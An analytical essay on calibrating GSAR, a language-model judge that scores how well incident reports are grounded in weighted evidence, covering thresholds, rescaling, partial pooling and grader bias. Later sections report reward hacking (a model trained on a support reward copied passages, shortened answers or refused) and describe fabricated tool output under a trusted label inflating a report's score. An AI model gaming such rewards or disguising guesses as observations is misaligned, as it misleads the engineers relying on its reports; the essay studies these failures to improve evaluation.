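| Score | Reports last month | Graded | Unsound among those graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | 700 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 16 |
| Below 0.65 | 100 | 40 | 30 |

Of the 120 graded reports, 50 (42%) are unsound. But the top band makes up 70% of all reports, so the estimate for the whole month is 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 75% = 22.5%.

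The graders' marks on individual claims show why a score is wrong. If the judge accepted a claim that the graders rejected, the error is in the judge's label, and new weights may not help. Graders can also be wrong about their own sources, and calibration then copies the mistake.

When dividing the sample, the team should keep all reports on one outage in the same part. Otherwise the test reports will resemble the fitting reports too closely. Lyu and colleagues divided SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each article, in the same way, keeping each article's summaries together.

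If the team stores every claim's label, ordinary code can recompute GSAR's score under new weights without calling the judge again. Kamelhar recommends storing the labels for this reason. The team should also store the evidence, because a future judge will need it.

A convincing test takes many reports. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the reports it sends are unsound, a bank needs to check 59 sent reports and find none unsound, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one is unsound, it needs 93. Comparing two versions of a judge also takes many reports. Suppose they make different decisions on 10 test reports and the new version is right on 8. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

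### Why start with the threshold?

The threshold for sending a report is a single number, so a few grades can improve it. If the score only decides whether a report goes out, rescaling it has the same effect as moving the threshold. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.94 into about 0.80, so a threshold of 0.80 on the new scale sends the same reports as 0.94 on the old one. Rescaling is worth doing separately when people want to read the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm from an error against the harm from a delay.

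The 16-label result comes from an audit by Afrin and Shihab, who also fitted formulas on the new task itself. When they fitted temperature scaling to 16 local answers and tested it on 24 others, the Brier score improved by 0.171 on average. The scaling did harm in 9% of cases (confidence interval 0% to 24%), or 5% with the second answer-writing model.

They compare that 9% with the 34% for Platt scaling fitted on another task, but the two results differ in both the formula and the source of the labels. Switching to local labels reduced the harm rate from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, where the confidence intervals overlap. Local labels probably help Platt scaling more because its added constant transfers badly between tasks. The labels came from automatic checks such as unit tests. Human graders can disagree with each other, so 16 of their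 labels could be too few.

Afrin and Shihab also used local labels in a statistical test that rejects a borrowed formula only when its error must exceed a set limit. In simulations with 1,024 labels, the test rejected only 12.8% of the formulas whose error exceeded the limit, so a team with a few dozen labels should use them to adjust the judge rather than to run this test.

Better probabilities can still lead to worse decisions. One part of the audit accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5, and counted each withheld answer as a loss of 0.5. The average loss was 0.507 with raw scores and 0.728 after Platt scaling, because many scores fell below 0.5 and the share of answers accepted dropped from 74% to 37%. The scaling formula was fitted on all the other tasks pooled together, so this result isn't evidence against the 16-label local fit. But it shows why a team has to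 choose the threshold again after changing the scale.

GSAR gives a fully supported report a score of exactly 1, which temperature scaling can't lower because its log-odds are infinite. It may be simpler to skip the formula and use the share of sound reports in each score band. In the example above, that share is 90% in the top band, which is enough for a deployment that needs 80%. A deployment that needs 95% would have to look for a higher threshold within the band.

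### What 100 labels can do

Dirichlet calibration has many more numbers to fit than temperature scaling. It takes the logarithms of the judge's probabilities for each possible rating, multiplies them by a matrix, adds constants and converts the result back to probabilities. With five possible ratings, the matrix and constants contain 30 numbers to fit.

Lyu and colleagues tested Dirichlet calibration with 100 training items on three benchmarks whose full training sets had between 960 and 11,121 items. On all three, the error was within 0.011 of what the full set gave. On DynaSent, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, the uncorrected judge had an error of 0.728, which calibration reduced to 0.501 with 100 items and 0.491 with 1,000. Fine-tuning the judge instead gave an error of 0.510 with 100 items, slightly worse than calibration, and 0.451 with 1,000, which was clearly better.

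Labeling these 100 items took 300 to 500 ratings, because three to five people rated each one. The results are for ratings of single qualities, such as coherence, and did not involve evidence weights.

Another method corrects the judge's labels. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted a table that converts each label from the judge into a human label. They describe this as a regression, but with almost no regularisation it amounts to finding, for each label the judge gives, the label that people most often gave to the same items. They fitted the table on up to 100 examples for each of 29 tasks.

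On one medical task, giving Claude 3 Sonnet examples of each category raised its agreement with a nurse from 6% to 80%. The gain was this large mainly because, without examples, the model kept answering "non-serious" where the nurse had written "not medical". One or two examples per category were enough for a large improvement.

Such cases inflate the paper's average improvement of 142%. Agreement on the fluency of SummEval summaries rose from 4.5% to 80%. But most of the human ratings for fluency are 5 out of 5, so a table that converted every label to a 5 would probably have done about as well. On a few tasks, the conversion made agreement slightly worse.

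A grounding judge could use the same method on claims. If local graders usually reject the claims that GSAR's judge calls "complementary", the table would relabel them as unsupported before the weights apply. Forty reports with five labelled claims each provide 200 labels, but these carry less information than 200 independent labels because claims in the same report tend to share errors.

Calibration can fail when there are very few labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), some attempts to rescale a judge using five human-rated items produced no usable fit. This can happen if, for example, the judge gave all five the same score.

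### How many labels do the weights need?

The closest published method to fitting local evidence weights is SAJA. Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, have a language model score a text on several dimensions, such as accuracy and coherence, in a single call. A small statistical model then learns from human labels how to combine the scores. They say that 100 to 500 labels are typical, and they tested what happens with fewer than the full number:

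| Benchmark | Measure | 20% of labels | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | Correlation with human scores | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (better of two answers) | AUC (0.5 is chance) | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| LLM-Rubric (good or bad conversation) | AUC | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Kola and colleagues' conclusion that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit holds for SummEval but not for MT-Bench. On SummEval, 20% of the labels is roughly 250 to 320. On MT-Bench, 20% is at least 400, and the result was no better than chance.

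Combining several dimensions usually worked better than calibrating a single score, but not on every measure. On SummEval, rank correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.74. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.86, but AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.82. Lyu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they ran SAJA on 11 benchmarks with a small judge model, a coarser set of dimensions and up to 1,500 labels. The average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.468 or 0.474, depending on the version.

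To use this approach for grounding, a team could replace the dimensions with counts of supported and unsupported claims for each evidence type. The model could then learn a high weight for unsupported diagnoses without also having to give supported ones a high weight. But eight evidence types would require 16 inputs, twice the number of weights in GSAR.

Dawes's rule suggests fitting GSAR's eight weights on 120 to 160 reports, so a team that sets aside a third of its reports needs 180 to 240 in all. Kamelhar's 100 to 200 should therefore be enough to tune the thresholds but is rather low for the weights, especially as some evidence types will appear in only a few reports.

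### Partial pooling

A team with too few grades to fit the weights from scratch can start from shared weights and move part of the way towards its own data. For each weight, the estimate is

w = B·w_shared + (1 − B)·w_local

B = (s²/n) / (s²/n + t²)

B is the share given to the shared value, often called the prior. Here n is the number of graded reports that bear on the weight, s is the typical error in an estimate from a single report, and t is how much the true weight varies between deployments. B is large when local grades are few or noisy, and small when deployments differ a lot.

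Suppose the shared weight for a runbook is 0.60, the local grades alone suggest 0.90, and for illustration s is 0.5 and t is 0.15. The last three columns give the expected squared error of each approach, averaged over deployments:

| Graded reports (n) | B | Pooled weight | Error, shared value only | Error, local grades only | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 0.0118 |
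| 16 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.0225 | 0.0156 | 0.0092 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |

With these values, the shared weight counts as much as about 11 local reports (s²/t²). Pooling halves the error at n = 10 but makes little difference at n = 100. Both can happen in the same graded set, since n is counted separately for each type. If all 100 reports cite tool readings but only 10 rely on the absence of a signal, the weight for absence should stay much closer to its shared value than the weight for tool readings does.

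GSAR's weights affect the score jointly, so a team would normally fit them all at once. It can do this by adding a penalty to the loss function for moving each weight away from its shared value:

L(w) + k · sum of (w − w_shared)²

A larger k has the same effect as a smaller t.

Partial pooling can use both expert judgement and data. The shared values can start as an expert table and later be replaced by averages learned from many deployments. The value of t can come from the spread between those deployments or, if there are none yet, from an expert's estimate of how much deployments are likely to differ. Local grades gain influence as they accumulate.

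The method works badly for a deployment that is unlike the others. Suppose the true runbook weight in one company is 0.10 because nobody has updated the runbooks for years. With 16 grades, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 0.047, three times the error from using the local grades alone. If an expert knows that the runbooks are outdated, the team should lower the starting value before fitting.

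Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, analyse a similar compromise. They want to rank N items by human preference when human comparisons are scarce but comparisons by language models are plentiful. Human comparisons alone have to determine N − 1 separate scores. If the ranking must instead follow patterns found in the models' preferences, only a few numbers remain, d in their notation. With n human comparisons, relying on the models gives the smaller expected error, to a first approximation, when

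n·Δ < (N − 1 − d) / 2

where Δ is the error that would remain even if the d numbers were perfect. For 21 items, with d = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the models help up to about 190 human comparisons and do harm after that. Cai and colleagues therefore let the data decide how far to rely on the models, by checking how well each setting predicts human comparisons left out of the fit.

### Could new weights repair GSAR's negative correlation?

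Kamelhar compared GSAR's scores with grades from Claude Opus 4.7, which resembles a calibration test with a language model in place of human graders. Opus graded 50 single claims and 50 overreaching summaries, and marked whether it would send each one. Kamelhar ran the grader twice, once with strict general instructions and once with instructions to grade as a diagnostic engineer, who accepts the absence of evidence as a legitimate finding.

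| Texts | Grader's instructions | Rank correlation with GSAR's score (95% interval) | Same decision on sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | Strict | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.70) | 100% |
| Single claims | Engineer | 0.25 (−0.04 to 0.53) | 68% |
| Overreaching summaries | Strict | −0.24 (−0.49 to 0.02) | 48% |
| Overreaching summaries | Engineer | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.00) | 50% |

The results for single claims are less independent than they look, because the grader saw the labels that GSAR's judge had assigned. For the summaries, it saw the summary, the evidence and the original FEVER statement with its correct label, but not the judge's labels. Kamelhar argues that the two negative results would hold for any reasonable grader, but both come from one model reading the same 50 summaries. Even if other models agreed with it, human graders might not, since consensus among language models "is not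 human alignment", according to the subtitle of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*.

Moving the threshold or rescaling the score can't fix a negative rank correlation, because neither changes the order of the reports. Reversing the scale would turn −0.24 into 0.24, but GSAR would then send the reports with the least support. New weights can change the order, but this only helps if the judge's labels are right.

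For example, incident report A has one supported reading, two supported statements that a signal is absent, and one unsupported inference. Report B has two supported readings and one unsupported inference. A trusted grader prefers B because statements like "no alert fired" and "the log has no restart entry" give little information about the cause.

| Weight for an absent signal | Report A | Report B |
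|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (default) | 2.40 / 3.00 = 0.80 | 2.00 / 2.60 = 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 1.40 / 2.00 = 0.70 | 2.00 / 2.60 = 0.77 |

Any weight below 0.50 gives the same ranking of the reports as the grader's. But if the judge had wrongly accepted A's inference, every claim in A would count as supported, and A would score 1 under any positive weights. Only a better judge or corrected labels would fix this error.

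Kamelhar's explanation for the summaries, that accepted statements about absence offset fabrications elsewhere, suggests that new weights could help. If the grader had objected to those statements themselves, the engineer's instructions should have raised the correlation, but they didn't. Both versions of the grader may instead have objected to the fabrications, while the statements about absence raised GSAR's score. The pipeline saves every claim's label, so Kamelhar could check this by recomputing the 50 scores with a lower weight for those statements, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

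Even a positive result would need to be tested on other summaries, because seven adjustable weights can easily fit a chance pattern in 50 grades, nearly all of which are low.

Lowering the weight may also be the wrong fix, because GSAR gives the same weight, 0.70, to two different kinds of claim. "The passages do not mention a restart" describes what a search returned, while "the restart log has no entry for today" can be strong evidence that nobody restarted the machine. Splitting the type in two would let a team keep the second kind at a high weight, though each new type would need its own grades.

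### When the judge model changes

The same weights and thresholds can produce very different decisions with a different judge. Of 200 overreaching summaries, GSAR sent 135 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 24 with Opus 4.7. Kamelhar advises retuning the threshold after changing the judge, and periodically checking the settings against a stable set of human grades even when the model's name stays the same.

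Recalibrating for a new judge takes much less work than the first calibration. The human grades describe the reports, so they stay valid, and the team only has to run the new judge on the stored reports and evidence. It can then choose a new threshold and check whether the weights still help. Kola and colleagues designed SAJA so that a team can replace the judge without rebuilding the rest. They leave open whether a combining model fitted to one judge works with another, so the team should refit that model too.

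The team will need new grades if the agent starts writing a different kind of report or the deployment's rules change. The team should also replace some of the test reports from time to time, because if it compares many judges on the same 60 reports, it will eventually pick one that happens to suit those 60.

A judge can change without anyone noticing. During Kamelhar's larger study, a login problem made four runs switch to a simple rule-based judge. All four produced identical label patterns, which would have looked like agreement between different models in a table of results. Kamelhar found the problem by inspecting the stored claims. Operators could catch such a failure sooner by rerunning the judge on a few dozen stored reports every week and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

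## Can a deployment's own idea of authority mislead its judge?

Local calibration assumes that the local graders are right. Suppose a company's runbook lists a full disk as the cause of long request queues, but this has been wrong since the company replaced its storage system last year. The graders trust the runbook, so they accept every incident report that attributes a long queue to a full disk. A judge fitted to their grades learns to accept those reports too. It also does well on the test reports because the same graders marked them, even though engineers keep clearing disks that aren't full.

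### When agreement looks like accuracy

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, put the problem into a formula. Let θ be the share of reports that are sound, s the share of sound reports that graders accept, and α the share of unsound reports that they accept. The graders then accept a share

r = s·θ + α·(1 − θ)

Suppose the graders accept every sound report and 30% of the unsound ones. A judge that agrees with them 100% of the time will also accept 30% of the unsound reports.

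If the company knew s and α, it could calculate the true share as (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.80. Without them, it generally can't determine the true share from one grade per report. Choi and colleagues also show how to correct a judge's measured error rates for graders' mistakes, but the correction assumes that the judge and the graders err independently. A judge fitted to those graders is likely to break that assumption because it has learned their errors.

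*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) produced the same illusion with artificial errors. Models seemed to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong when the training and validation data contained the same errors.

Adding a second rater may not reveal the problem, because two raters can agree and still be wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that annotation teams often treat agreement as a stand-in for truth. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored whether pairs of database entries described the same thing, and the researchers already knew the answers. The two agreed almost perfectly (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but while their average scores were right for every matching pair, they were right for only 82.7% of the pairs that didn't match.

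Shared mistakes can do more harm than random ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62. Two other sets of labels were more accurate overall but had systematic errors, and their estimates were even further from the truth. A team's trust in an old runbook produces systematic errors, so adding graders from the same team won't average them out.

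### A trusted source with gaps

A source can also mislead a judge without containing any errors. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, tested a judge that checks medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of things such as drugs and diseases and the known relations between them. For each claim, language models estimate the probability p that the retrieved passages support it. A separate program looks up the claim's drug, disease or other terms in the graph and gives the claim a plausibility score k between 0 and 1. The judge combines the two into a probability P:

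log-odds(P) = β·log-odds(p) + (1 − β)·log-odds(k)

If the program can't link the claim to the graph, the judge uses p alone.

Ji and colleagues compared two graphs. DRKG, which researchers built to find new uses for existing drugs, covers 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims. BioPortal, which joins several medical vocabularies, covers 94.2%. The table gives the "hallucination rate", the percentage of claims that the judge labelled contradicted:

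| Model that wrote the answers | Passages only | With DRKG | With BioPortal | With BioPortal and gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6 | 27.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 9.1 |

DRKG nearly doubled the rate for Meditron3-8B, but BioPortal barely changed it. Ji and colleagues attribute the rise to false contradictions. In one example, the judge rejects a correct claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach because the graph lacks that pair of terms.

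The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The rate is based on the judge's own count, and DRKG halved it for Med-Qwen2-7B. The overall averages that Ji and colleagues report (29.2% with passages only, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with gated BioPortal) also don't match the averages of these rows (19.9%, 21.1% and 15.0%), although both sets are highest with DRKG and lowest with gated BioPortal.

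The graphs' scoring methods differ too. For DRKG, the part of k that comes from the graph can't exceed 0.5 before any rescaling, even if the relation fits perfectly, while a direct link in BioPortal scores 0.9. Some of DRKG's apparent contradictions may therefore come from its scoring scale rather than from gaps in the graph.

Gating restricts when the graph can change a verdict. The judge uses the formula only if the passages strongly favour the claim (p above 0.7) and the graph score is strongly against it (k below 0.3). Otherwise it keeps p. Both conditions held for 12.3% of the claims linked to the graph.

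Ji and colleagues give the example of a claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The claim scores p = 0.93 against the passages because they don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin. It scores k = 0.05 against the graph, and the reported combined score is 0.18, so it fails. But with the β of 0.7 that they recommend, the formula gives 0.72, which passes their cut-off of 0.5. Getting 0.18 requires a β of about 0.26. A team that copies the recommended settings could therefore approve the claim even with a correct graph.

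Gating also doesn't distinguish a graph that conflicts with a claim from one that contains nothing about the claim, since both can produce a low k. DRKG's scores cluster below 0.3, so the rule would apply almost indiscriminately. Ji and colleagues don't report a gated version.

Ji and colleagues also compared the judge with two human annotators, who labelled 86 claims. Their labels matched the passages-only verdicts 63.4% of the time and the gated BioPortal verdicts 69.8% of the time, a difference of five or six claims. Ji and colleagues describe the 86 as claims on which the two versions disagreed. In that case no label could match both versions, yet the percentages add up to more than 100, so the figures probably include other claims as well. The annotators also had to judge from the passages alone, so the comparison can't show that the graph made the verdicts medically more accurate.

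Even so, the study supports weighting a source by whether it covers the claim, as well as by its authority. Suppose a company trusts its service catalogue completely, but the catalogue lists only 60% of the company's services. The judge should follow the catalogue when it lists a different owner for a service than the report does, but if the service isn't listed, the catalogue is no evidence against the report, however official the catalogue is.

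Coverage also varies with the questions. DRKG covered 78% of the pairs in a set of consumer questions, many about drugs, but only 45% in a set based on research papers. When the graph changed a verdict, the change was right 72% of the time for drug side effects and 51% of the time for genes and diseases. A single weight for the whole graph would not reflect these differences.

No deployment's graders took part in this study, but its tuning shows how much labels can depend on their source. Ji and colleagues tuned the judge on labels from GPT-4.1. When GPT-4o labelled the same claims, its labels matched GPT-4.1's on 96.2% of those from the research questions but only 32.1% of those from a Reddit health forum. On the forum questions, a judge that closely matched one model's labels would look unreliable when measured against the other's.

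### Evidence under the wrong label

Anyone who can place material under a trusted label can give it the weight assigned to that label. Kamelhar acknowledges that GSAR would give a fabricated tool output a high weight, and suggests checking where outputs came from, but leaves defences outside the paper's scope. The same problem can arise by accident, as when a script copies an engineer's guess into a log and the guess is then weighted as a log entry.

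Suppose such an entry blames the runaway job in the five-claim incident report. The judge treats the diagnosis as supported by a row of tool output, and the score rises from 0.757 to 3.80 / 4.10 = 0.927, so the system sends the report. The higher weight causes little of this rise, since the report would score 0.919 if the diagnosis counted as a supported inference. Weights increase the danger more when a system uses them to choose between sources, as in the reranking experiment, where false documents with trusted labels were harder to keep out.

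A partial defence is to have the program that runs each tool record the evidence type, so that the text can't change it. This would stop a chat message from passing as a metrics query, but it wouldn't catch the guess in the log.

### Training a system on the score

Kamelhar proposes using GSAR's scores and labels to train models, but has not tried it. Kamelhar expects the training to make models prefer claims based on tool output over inferences. That would be good if the models ran more checks, but they could also earn higher scores by copying out more readings or by wording a guess as an observation.

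The closest evidence comes from rewards without evidence weights. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support:

| Training | Supported sentences (%) | Words copied from passages (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match with known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
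| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The model reached a nearly perfect score by copying and writing very little. Each penalty kept copying from increasing but led to more refusals. GSAR's default weights could reward copying even more, because they give readings more weight than diagnoses.

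Pham and colleagues credited a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it added information not in the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the median share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%.

Models can also learn shortcuts from other rewards. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward that required every sentence to have support taught a model to give shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for factual precision added facts that were less relevant, and its answers beat the original model's in 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised its win rate to 54.4%. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from its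 own, much shorter run of FactGRPO, whose reward also includes relevance.

### Checks from outside the deployment

The most direct remedy is to test some claims against outcomes that don't depend on the graders' opinion. An incident team often learns the real cause once a repair works, and can then see which earlier reports its graders should have rejected. If 40 reports prove unsound and the graders had accepted 12 of them, the estimate of α is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Adding ordinary grades won't narrow that margin. Confirmed causes may also come mostly from the easier incidents.

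The entity study shows that known answers can expose errors that agreement hides. Known answers may also be more useful for checking reports directly than for calibrating a judge. Choi and colleagues compared the two uses for estimating how often a model answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Calibrating a judge needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images, even under favourable assumptions.

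Outside graders can find mistakes too. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had passed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues re-examined 141 disputed labels on summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026). Where two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the new graders sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other.

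These graders were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, so the explanations may have influenced them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) warns that when people label data with an earlier judge's assessment in view, their labels inflate agreement for judges that resemble the earlier one. Outside graders should therefore mark the claims before seeing any verdict. They are best used for questions of fact, such as whether a log shows a drop in requests, because they may not know which protocol a hospital's staff must follow.

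### Limits on the weights, and publishing them

Partial pooling pulls a deployment's weights towards the shared ones, but the pull weakens as local grades accumulate, even if every grade repeats the same mistake. A fixed limit on how far local calibration can move a weight stays the same however many grades there are. Suppose tool output stays at 1.00, the shared runbook weight is 0.60, and local calibration may move the runbook weight by at most 0.15. A report with five supported runbook claims and one unsupported tool reading scores 0.75 at the shared weight. Without the limit, graders who treat the runbook as final might push its weight to 1.00, which would raise the score to 0.83, and the system would send the report. With the limit, the weight stops at 0.75, the score is 0.79, and the system rewrites the report.

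The same limit would keep the weight of a badly neglected runbook at 0.45 when it should be 0.10, so a team needs a way to override the limit, preferably with evidence from known outcomes. If most companies trust their runbooks too much, the shared weight will also be too high.

Publishing the weights with the score would let people outside the deployment question them. Someone who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from the company's view of its sources. With the weights and each claim's label and type, they can recalculate the score under other weights and see which claims failed. Kamelhar already recommends storing the labels, so publishing them would take little extra work. But publishing the weights would also show people which labels are worth imitating.

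Kamelhar's experiments test neither limits nor publication, so the case for both rests on how the formula behaves.
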